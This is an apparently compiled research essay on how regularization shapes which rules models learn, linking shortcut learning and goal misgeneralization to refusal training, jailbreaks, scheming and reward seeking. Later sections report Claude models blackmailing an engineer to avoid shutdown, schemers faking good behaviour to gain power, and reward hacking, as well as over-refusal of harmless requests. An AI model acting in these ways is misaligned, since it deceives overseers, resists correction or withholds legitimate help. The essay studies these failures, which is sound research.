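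The strength of weight decay can still matter a great deal. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) tested methods that use masks to teach a network which parts of an image to ignore. On one complex dataset, worst-group accuracy depended strongly on weight decay but hardly at all on how many training images had masks. Weight decay made little difference for one method, which had a strong penalty of its own.

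There is also a mathematical reason why weight decay can strengthen a shortcut. Suppose a linear model has to identify a digit from its shape x and its color y. Shape determines the answer, and color has a correlation of 0.9 with shape. With both inputs scaled to variance 1, an L2 penalty gives the weights

w_x = (1 + τ − 0.81) / ((1 + τ)² − 0.81)

w_y = 0.9τ / ((1 + τ)² − 0.81)

where τ is the effective strength of the penalty.

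| τ | Weight on shape | Weight on color |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The penalty favors spreading weight across correlated inputs such as shape and color, because a single weight of 1 gives a penalty of 1² = 1, while two weights of 0.5 give only 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. A very strong penalty shrinks both weights, but the model then relies on color almost as much as on shape.

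In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) analyzed the general version of this problem, with many inputs and noisy data. They proved that, with enough data and under certain assumptions about the inputs, the penalty with the lowest test loss lies in a range where a stronger penalty still increases reliance on the shortcut. So tuning weight decay on ordinary test data could make a model less robust when the correlation changes. Removing the penalty doesn't reliably fix this either. In their experiments on colored digits and on photographs of boats and trucks, a two-layer network with far more parameters than it needed used the shortcut even when the penalty was close to zero.

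### Better players with the wrong goal

CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent avoids obstacles and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced it to test whether agents can play levels they have never seen. After training on 500 levels without added regularization, an agent solved 99.2% of those levels but only 80.3% of new ones.

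Cobbe and colleagues found that L2 regularization and dropout both narrowed the gap between an agent's performance on training levels and on new ones. The best L2 penalty was 0.0001, and the best dropout rate was 0.1. Dropout helped less, and the agents that used it needed longer training. Adding randomness to the agent's actions gave a larger benefit. Training on more varied levels also worked very well. An agent trained on 16,000 levels with no added regularization solved 97.8% of new ones.

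Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, likewise found that dropout and L2 regularization helped agents playing Atari games learn more general features. These features made later fine-tuning on similar games more efficient, much as higher weight decay in pretraining did for Han and colleagues' language models.

But the coin in CoinRun was always at the far right, so these scores can't show whether an agent was trying to reach the coin or just the end of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end, then tested them with the coin placed at random. The agents still avoided obstacles skillfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

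A regularizer can help an agent play new levels without correcting this goal. It may discourage memorized moves that work only in particular levels, but getting the coin and running to the end earn the same reward in every training level. Suppose an agent survives to the end of 80% of new levels without regularization and 90% with it, and ignores the coin either way. After the coin is moved, the regularized agent will run past it more often because it dies less often on the way. These numbers are invented because Cobbe and colleagues didn't move the coin and Langosco and colleagues didn't vary a regularizer.

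Even two parts of the same agent can learn different shortcuts from the same data. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic gave high values to positions beside the final wall, whether or not a coin was there. When they made that wall passable, the actor went straight through it in all 114 cases. The actor had apparently learned to move right, not to reach the wall that the critic valued.

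### How many counterexamples training needs

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and larger shares helped further. The share needed differs between games, however. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the share of levels that distinguish the intended goal from a shortcut in three maze games. Ordinary training needed about 10% in two games and 1% in the third.

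A simple bound helps explain why small shares can fail. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels, and suppose the total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1. An agent that follows the shortcut perfectly loses nothing in the other levels, so

best possible average reward − average reward from the shortcut ≤ α

If α is 0.01, the shortcut lowers performance by at most one percentage point, so training that comes within one point of the best possible result may never correct it. The waterbirds on land posed a similar problem, because they were too rare to have much effect on the average.

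Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore trained agents on levels with high regret. Regret is the best possible reward in a level minus the reward the agent gets. An agent that ignores the cheese in a maze has high regret wherever the cheese is away from its usual corner, so it trains on those levels more often. They proved that an ideal version of this method prevents goal misgeneralization within the levels it can choose from. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods they tested worked when 1% of the levels were distinguishing. The strongest method worked in all three games at every nonzero percentage of distinguishing levels they tried, the lowest being 0.001%.

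However, the strongest method used the exact maximum reward possible in each level, which researchers can calculate for a small maze but not for most real tasks. In a game with keys and chests, one method that estimated this maximum did worse than ordinary training. All the methods also need a correct reward in the unusual levels. A safety trainer who doesn't recognize a disguised harmful request would reward the wrong answer, and revisiting that request more often would reinforce the mistake.

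### Pruning and random defenses in image models

Pruning can harm rare examples even when average accuracy barely changes. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) showed that pruning image classifiers disproportionately harmed performance on a small set of unusual images. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) found that pruning on CelebA particularly affected underrepresented groups. These results support testing a pruned language model on unusual harmful requests as well as common ones.

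Stochastic activation pruning was proposed as a defense against adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to cause errors. It drops activations at random while the model is running, is more likely to keep the larger ones, and rescales those that remain. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) defeated it in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* by averaging the gradient over many random draws, which reduced the defended model's accuracy on small color images to zero. The randomness had mostly made the gradient harder to estimate. A language model that keeps dropout on while answering could have the same weakness, so testers should use attacks that average over its randomness.

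### What carries over to language models

The group experiments suggest a way to test refusal training. Sorting requests by whether they are harmful and whether they contain alarming words gives four groups:

| | Alarming words | Ordinary words |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Refuse (common) | Refuse (rare) |
| Harmless request | Answer (rare) | Answer (common) |

Many disguised requests belong in the top right group, and questions such as how to kill a computer process belong in the bottom left. A model that relies on alarming words gets both wrong, so its attack success and over-refusal rates are both high. If the results on birds and faces carry over, strong weight decay alone could worsen both problems, but combining it with more emphasis on the two rare groups during training could reduce them. Researchers could check this by varying weight decay and the training objective separately,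 as Sagawa and colleagues did.

The need for examples that separate the rules probably applies to language models too, because it doesn't depend on the type of network. Shah and colleagues describe a similar failure in Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model. They gave it ten worked examples in which the values of two unknowns had to be requested before the answer was calculated. When a new problem had no unknowns, Gopher often produced a redundant question anyway, such as "What's 6?" The examples appeared only in the prompt, so no regularizer acted while the model learned the wrong pattern.

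The useful amount of regularization probably doesn't carry over to safety training in language models. The strong L2 penalties were 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual value and worked on networks that could otherwise fit all their training data. Safety training is often too short for weight decay to have much effect, and stronger L2 didn't help even the small language model in these experiments. Group DRO also needs someone to define the groups in advance, while attackers can find new ways to disguise harmful requests after training ends.

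Language models also go through several stages of training, unlike the agents in CoinRun. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how one stage affects the next by training 108 agents to find objects of particular shapes and colors in mazes. Most of the agents learned one goal and then another. In tests with two objects, they often still valued features of the first goal, even if the second goal didn't share them. When the goals did share a feature, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about the second goal's new feature.

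Something similar could happen with refusal. If a model has already learned to react to alarming words, it may learn little about harm itself from more training examples with those words. But Brown and Young trained each agent only once and didn't vary regularization. A statistical model that ignored training order also predicted the agents' preferences almost as well as one that included it, so the order probably had a fairly small effect overall. Repeating the experiment with different amounts of weight decay in each stage would show whether decay helps an agent abandon its first goal or only makes it learn the second more slowly.

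## What theories of inductive bias predict

In the experiments with images and games, the same regularizer could weaken a shortcut in one setting and strengthen it in another. A linear model with two inputs can show why, because it learns different rules from the same data depending on whether it is trained with weight decay, sparsity or dropout. Debates about the goals of future AI systems involve a similar ambiguity, since many different goals could lead to good performance in training.

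### Two cues that always agree

Suppose a model decides whether to refuse a request by computing

output = a · s + b · h

and refuses if the output is positive. Here s is a surface cue, which measures how much the request looks like the refused training examples, and h is the true cue, which measures whether the request is harmful. In training, every harmful request has s = 2 and h = 1, and the correct output is 1. Every harmless request has s = −2 and h = −1, with a correct output of −1. Both kinds of request lead to the same equation:

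2a + b = 1

Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy it. The intended rule is a = 0 and b = 1, which ignores appearances.

An L2 penalty selects the pair with the smallest a² + b². Substituting b = 1 − 2a turns this sum into 5a² − 4a + 1, which is smallest when 10a − 4 = 0, so a = 0.4 and b = 0.2. On a harmful training request, the surface cue contributes 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 to the output and the true cue only 0.2. The penalty favors the surface cue because that cue is larger, so the same amount of weight on it produces more output.

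Sparse solutions usually come from an L1 penalty, |a| + |b|. Between a = 0 and a = 0.5, this equals a + (1 − 2a) = 1 − a, so it falls as the model shifts weight to the surface cue. Beyond 0.5 it rises. The penalty is smallest at a = 0.5 and b = 0, which puts no weight on harm.

For dropout, suppose training switches off each input half the time and doubles it the rest of the time. Let u = 2a and v = b be the contributions of the two cues. The average squared error is then

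(1 − u − v)² + u² + v²

where the last two terms come from the random switching. Setting both derivatives to zero gives u = 1 − u − v and v = 1 − u − v, so each cue contributes 1/3. Dropout penalizes contributions rather than weights, so the larger cue has no advantage.

A jailbreak can flip the surface cue, so that a harmful request has s = −2 and h = 1. A harmless request that looks harmful has s = 2 and h = −1.

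| Rule | a | b | Ordinary harmful request | Disguised harmful request | Harmless request that looks harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest L2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Smallest L1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Dropout | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Intended rule | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The L2 and L1 solutions answer the disguised request and refuse the harmless one. Dropout does better, but it still leaves the model on the boundary between answering and refusing, and it gets that far only because there is a single surface cue. With three surface cues, each of the four cues would contribute 1/5, so a disguise that flipped all three surface cues would produce a score of 1/5 − 3/5 = −0.4, and the model would comply.

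A stronger L2 penalty doesn't help. If λ is its strength, minimizing (1 − 2a − b)² + λ(a² + b²) gives

a = 2 / (5 + λ) and b = 1 / (5 + λ)

Stronger weight decay shrinks both weights but keeps their ratio at 2 to 1, so the output on the disguised request is negative at every strength. The output is also negative without weight decay, because gradient descent that starts from zero always changes the two weights in the same 2-to-1 ratio and reaches 0.4 and 0.2.

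Pruning makes this solution worse, because magnitude pruning removes the smaller weight, which belongs to the true cue. Wanda would remove the same weight, because its score is 0.2 and the other weight's is 0.8.

### When a few examples separate the cues

Suppose the developer adds some disguised harmful requests to the training data, labeled correctly. The weights must now satisfy both 2a + b = 1 and −2a + b = 1, and only the intended rule does. Without a penalty on the weights, even a tiny share of such requests is enough, in principle, for the model to learn that rule.

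An L2 penalty can cancel their effect. If the disguised requests make up a share α of the data, let m = 1 − 2α and D = (4 + λ)(1 + λ) − 4m². The best weights are then

a = 2mλ / D and b = (4 + λ − 4m²) / D

The table shows the output on a disguised harmful request, where a positive number means refusal.

| L2 strength (λ) | 1% disguised requests | 10% disguised requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
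| 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| 1 | −0.45 | −0.10 |

When the training data contains few disguised requests, a moderate penalty leads the model to get them wrong, because those errors add less to the training objective than a larger weight on the true cue would. Strong L2 regularization had a similar effect on the classification of photographs of waterbirds on land. More varied examples and stronger weight decay can therefore work against each other, although developers might well try both at once.

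But unlike the two-weight model, a large network can memorize its rare examples. This is probably why strong regularization helped in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments once the training objective targeted the worst-performing group.

### Learned features

The example's main limitation is that it fixes the sizes of its cues. A language model learns its own features, mostly during pretraining, and nobody knows in advance whether the feature for harm or the one for appearance will be larger. If the sizes were reversed, with the surface cue at 1 and the true cue at 2, then on a disguised harmful request the L2 solution would output 0.6, the L1 solution would output 1, and dropout would still give 0. Sparsity would then be the best choice instead of the worst.

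It is difficult to measure which feature is larger, because most test prompts, too, are as harmful or harmless as their wording suggests. More than half of the attention heads in a Llama-2 model could distinguish harmful instructions from harmless ones, but a head that responded only to alarming words might have passed the same test.

Depth also changes the solution that weight decay produces. If each cue passes through two successive weights, an L2 penalty on both acts like an L1 penalty on their product, as it does for the two factors of an attention matrix. The solution then moves from (0.4, 0.2) to (0.5, 0). Real transformers are far more complicated, so this shift is a reason to distrust the example's exact numbers, but it does not predict that weight decay makes models ignore harm.

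The example also assumes that training runs until the penalty has had its full effect, while safety training usually stops long before that.

### Does simplicity favor the intended goal?

One optimistic argument is that regularization favors simple solutions, and a general rule is simpler than a long list of special cases. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) describes a network that trained on 992 of the 100 million possible four-digit addition problems and still generalized to new ones. Memorizing the 992 answers would have fit the training data just as well.

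Networks can represent solutions that fail to generalize, but training seldom finds them. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Goldstein and colleagues that rewarded networks for failing on separate validation data. These networks fit the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on test data, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%, even though its path through weight space often passed close to these bad solutions.

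This argument explains why a model would learn a general rule instead of memorizing examples, but not which rule it would learn. It therefore doesn't establish that stronger regularization would make models refuse a wider range of harmful requests. "Refuse short questions with alarming words" is also a general rule, and perhaps a simpler one than "refuse whatever would help somebody do serious harm". The CoinRun agents that ignored the coin had likewise learned a general rule other than the intended one.

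A more worrying possibility is that a simple goal leads an AI to behave well only for strategic reasons. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, defines a schemer as a model that tries to do well in training as part of a plan to gain power for itself or other AIs later. His main argument is that doing well in training may be a good way to gain power, whatever the model wants the power for. If so, a very wide variety of goals would produce good performance, while a model that performs well without scheming needs much more specific goals.

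Carlsmith estimates that a model somewhat above human level, trained with standard methods, has about a 25% chance of scheming. This estimate assumes that the model pursues goals coherently and understands its situation, including how its developers train it. Simplicity is part of the argument because a schemer could have almost any goal, so training could select for a very simple one.

Carlsmith gives this simplicity argument little independent weight. An honest model and a schemer that fakes honesty both need a detailed concept of honesty, so the schemer can be simpler only in how it uses that concept. The schemer also has to work out why good behavior serves its plan and watch for chances to escape. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of this extra reasoning substantially outweighs the advantage in simplicity.

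The predicted effect of regularization on scheming depends on what the regularizer penalizes. A penalty on the complexity of the stored goal might slightly favor scheming, while a limit on computation, such as the added time pressure Carlsmith suggests, should work against it. Weight decay, dropout and setting weights to zero don't directly penalize long reasoning, so none of them is an obvious way to exploit the schemer's main disadvantage, the extra reasoning it has to do.

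He also discusses how regularization could act more directly, by changing the goal of a model that is already scheming. Such a model's exact goal no longer affects how it behaves in training, so selecting for performance doesn't preserve that goal. Weight decay or another pressure could then shift the model among the many goals that would also lead to scheming. This would make scheming less useful for protecting the model's current goal, but it wouldn't make the next goal any safer.

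### Counting possible goals

Carlsmith's argument is partly a counting argument, which *counting arguments in ai safety* (2026) describes as concluding that an X is likely because the space being drawn from contains many more Xs than Ys. Belrose and Pope object that the same reasoning would also prove that neural networks can't generalize. The addition network could have implemented any of 19,999 to the power of 100 million mappings from problems to answers. Nearly all the mappings that get the 992 training problems right are wrong almost everywhere else, yet the trained network generalized.

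Critics blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favor one. The probability it gives an event depends on how someone divides the outcomes. It gives the event 50% if the only outcomes are that it happens or doesn't, but about 1% if there are a hundred ways for it not to happen and only one way for it to happen.

They also doubt that a model stores its goal in one place, separate from its other abilities, where training could put any goal. They expect training to produce many context-dependent habits, which people may later summarize as a goal. On this view, training on examples of good behavior mostly produces good behavior. They put the probability of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

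Several commenters on the essay defended a revised argument that counts settings of the weights rather than treating all functions as equally likely. Simple functions correspond to more settings. Suppose ten bits determine a model's behavior. A rule that fixes three of them leaves seven free, so 2⁷ = 128 settings produce it, while a rule that fixes eight leaves two free, so only 2² = 4 do. If all settings are equally likely, the simpler rule is 32 times as likely. This way of counting correctly predicts that networks generalize.

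One commenter argued that this version still supports concern about scheming, because a schemer with any goal would give the right answers in training, and "any goal" takes few bits to specify. Another replied that deep learning would hardly work if training usually produced unintended rules. For example, language models follow instructions in languages that their instruction data barely covered, and randomizing the coin's position in a few percent of CoinRun levels fixed most of the agents' behavior.

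Belrose and Pope have a strong case against counting all functions equally, but their 0.1% probability of scheming doesn't follow from it. Refuting an argument for scheming removes a reason to expect it, but a probability that low requires evidence against scheming. Their evidence for generalization also comes mostly from test data that resembles the training data. Robustness to jailbreaks depends on which learned patterns become more influential in unfamiliar situations, and they acknowledge that this is an open question.

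One argument from these theories does make a prediction about regularization. Neural networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change little, whereas a scheming model has to change its behavior sharply when subtle cues suggest that it could escape. Regularizers that favor smooth functions should therefore make scheming less likely. But refusing the right requests also requires sharp changes. "How do I kill a process?" and "How do I kill a person?" differ by one word, and a model that treats them similarly will either refuse the harmless request or answer the harmful one.

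### When a simpler solution wins despite a worse fit

The two-cue example assumes that several rules fit equally well. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model can learn a simpler rule even if it fits the training data slightly worse than the intended one. The paper uses singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning in models where many weight settings can produce the same behavior. The theory measures a solution's complexity with the local learning coefficient, k, which is lower when the solution lies in a broader, flatter region of weight space.

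The theory describes Bayesian learning, which assigns each region of weight space a probability based on the data. Let L be a solution's average loss on n training examples. The log-odds of a simple solution against a complex one are approximately

(k_complex − k_simple) · log n − n · (L_simple − L_complex)

The first term favors the simple solution and grows slowly with the amount of data, while the second favors the more accurate solution and grows in proportion to the data. As an invented example, suppose the complex solution's coefficient is 10 higher and its loss is 0.01 lower. With 1,000 examples, the log-odds are about 69 − 10 = 59 in favor of the simple solution. The two solutions are equally favored at around 9,100 examples, and the complex one is strongly favored at 20,000. A safety dataset of a few thousand examples could therefore be too small to favor the complex solution, even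 if it contains some requests that the two solutions handle differently.

If the data contains no such requests, the second term is zero and the first keeps growing, so more examples of the same kind would strengthen the preference for the simple rule.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues are especially concerned about whether models learn human values, because values are complex and many training datasets may allow a simpler, dangerous alternative. Under their theory, a regularizer that penalized complexity more heavily would make the problem worse, because it would take more data for training to favor the intended solution over the simpler one.

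Weight decay doesn't directly penalize this kind of complexity, because the breadth of a region in weight space doesn't determine how large its weights are. In Bayesian terms, an L2 penalty corresponds to a prior that favors small weights. If that prior is fixed, it appears in neither term of the formula, and its influence on the choice between solutions fades as n grows. But developers usually keep the penalty fixed relative to the average loss, so its influence doesn't fade, and it favors whichever solution has smaller weights, whether its region is broad or narrow.

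Ordinary training also isn't Bayesian learning, so the formula might not describe it at all. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) gives some evidence that it does, at least partly. In that experiment, an agent had to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and placed at random in the others. At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability. Later it headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and finally it went straight to the cheese. Its estimated complexity rose in steps as its regret fell.

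The theory predicts this order if more training acts like more data. The order also suggests that early stopping is risky, because training might end at the stage where the agent prefers the corner.

### Fixed refusals are easy to learn and easy to lose

The theories so far mostly concern which rule a model uses to recognize harm, but the answers that safety training rewards may matter just as much. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found that chat models often refuse in nearly the same words. About half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to 1,000 harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information". The most common five-word opening in responses to ordinary instructions appeared only about 1% of the time.

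One study tested whether a model learns a fixed refusal any differently from an irrelevant sentence. It fine-tuned models on ordinary instructions mixed with harmful ones, and paired every harmful instruction with either a fixed refusal or a fixed, fluent sentence unrelated to the request. Within roughly 100 steps, the models reproduced either sentence almost perfectly, including on harmful prompts they hadn't seen. So a model can learn to give a fixed refusal without learning anything about why a request is harmful, as long as it can tell which prompts belong to the harmful group.

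Zhang and colleagues also measured the gradients that different answers produced in the final layer of Llama-3-8B. The last column shows how closely each gradient's direction matched that of the fixed refusal's gradient.

| Target answer | Loss | Gradient size | Similarity to fixed refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 6.74 | 58.56 | 1.00 |
| Arbitrary fixed sentence | 7.09 | 54.37 | 0.30 |
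| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 4.30 | 26.22 | 0.23 |
| Answer written for the prompt | 1.23 | 7.34 | −0.05 |

The measurement used only four harmful prompts. The result is consistent with the idea that a fixed refusal is an unusual response that training has to force onto the model, but the answers differed in both length and content, so it's unclear which difference mattered.

As an alternative, Zhang and colleagues trained base models on answers that explain what is harmful about each request. They then fine-tuned the models on 10,000 ordinary instructions. The table shows the share of harmful answers before and after the fine-tuning.

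| Model | Fixed refusals | Chat model's usual refusals | Explanations written for each request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% → 74.8% | 46.5% → 63.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9% → 86.5% | 18.3% → 73.2% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9% → 79.8% | 37.7% → 68.7% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

Training on explanations gave the lowest rates of harmful answers both times, with over-refusal comparable to that of models trained on fixed refusals. But it didn't always make safety more durable. In Qwen, harmful answers rose by 30 percentage points with explanations and 26 with fixed refusals, so explanations led to a lower final rate only because the initial rate was much lower. The Llama results are better evidence of durability, since harmful answers rose by 26 points with explanations and 38 with fixed refusals. All nine models ended up giving harmful answers to most of the prompts.

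None of these experiments varied a regularizer. Theories based on simplicity suggest that stronger regularization could favor a fixed refusal, because a constant answer requires only one decision about the prompt. If the training refusals explain the harm, a model that looks only for alarming words will fit the data badly, because it also has to state what the harm is. Training on explanations therefore makes recognizing the actual harm useful for fitting the data, which weight decay can't do.

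### Teaching the reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence about explanations, from Anthropic's experiments on its Claude models. The tests placed a model in fictional ethical dilemmas where it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well. Misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%, even though the training closely resembled the test.

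They then generated new answers with instructions that encouraged the model to discuss its ethics and values, and removed those instructions before training. The training answers still showed good behavior, but more of them also explained it. Misbehavior fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

Training on 3 million tokens from a dataset much less similar to the test worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios like the test. In the smaller dataset, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice, so the assistant never had to choose an action of its own. The model trained on this advice also did better on a broader automated audit of misbehavior, whereas training directly on scenarios like the test had improved the test score but not the results of such audits.

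The quality of the answers was critical. In the last step of producing the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should act and why. When this step was skipped, the misbehavior rate was 19%. Skipping the rewriting of users' questions raised the rate only to 2%, which was within the margin of error.

It is unclear how much of the benefit came from the reasons themselves, because the rewritten answers may also have been more careful or more consistent, and Kutasov and colleagues didn't test equally polished answers without reasons. However, their experiments show that two datasets with the same good behavior can generalize very differently. The two-cue model is too simple to represent this effect, since every dataset that satisfies 2a + b = 1 is equivalent in it.

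Kutasov and colleagues think the original misbehavior came from gaps in safety training, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. AIs behave badly in many stories, and Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a test scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories of AIs behaving well reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

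If a model falls back on its pretrained habits in unfamiliar situations, a penalty that keeps it close to the pretrained model will preserve those habits, good or bad. Such a penalty should therefore be more useful after the habits have improved.

### Varied training can also favor reward seeking

Variety in training acts somewhat like a regularizer, because a trick that works in only one environment does little for overall performance. In CoinRun, training on more levels made agents much better at new ones. In reinforcement learning for language models, however, variety may favor a general strategy that is unwanted.

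*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) defines reward seeking as reasoning about what would earn a high reward and then acting on it. Reward hacking means earning a high reward through actions the designers didn't intend. If a model decided not to fake the results of a coding test only because it expected the grader to notice, it would be seeking reward without hacking it, and its behavior would look fine.

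Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as reward seeking. For example, if 10,000 training updates are spread evenly over 10 environments, a strategy that works in only one of them can benefit from about 1,000 updates. With 1,000 environments, that number falls to about 10. A strategy that works in every environment can benefit from all 10,000 updates in both cases.

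The starting probability of reward seeking also matters. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggests that even if a model rarely reasons about reward at first, training on a sufficient variety of environments can still make this the dominant strategy. But being genuinely helpful also works across environments, so the argument doesn't show that reward seeking must become dominant. Reward seeking would have an advantage mainly where the rewarded behavior differs from the intended behavior.

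The mathematics of selection also explains how a useless trait can spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. If z measures a trait in each answer and f is the factor by which training changes that answer's probability, with an average of 1, then

change in the average of z = Cov(f, z) + average of f · Δz

The covariance measures how strongly the trait is associated with success, and Δz is any change in the trait within the answers. Suppose half of a model's answers restate the question, and training multiplies their probability by 1.1 and that of the others by 0.9. The covariance is 0.05, so the share that restates the question rises from 50% to 55%. The share would rise even if restating the question didn't help make an answer correct and only tended to accompany correct answers, much like the surface cue that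 always accompanies harm.

The researchers tracked 15 internal features while a model trained on math problems for 20 steps. They trained only the layers after the one where they measured the features, which kept Δz at zero, and the equation accurately described how the features changed. Training also used a small KL penalty toward the original model, but its strength was fixed, so the result can't show whether a stronger penalty would stop useless traits from spreading.

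Evidence that reinforcement learning increases reward seeking is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of training and taught each one that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader wanted. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. The two models differ in too many ways to tell whether the variety of their training explains the different results.
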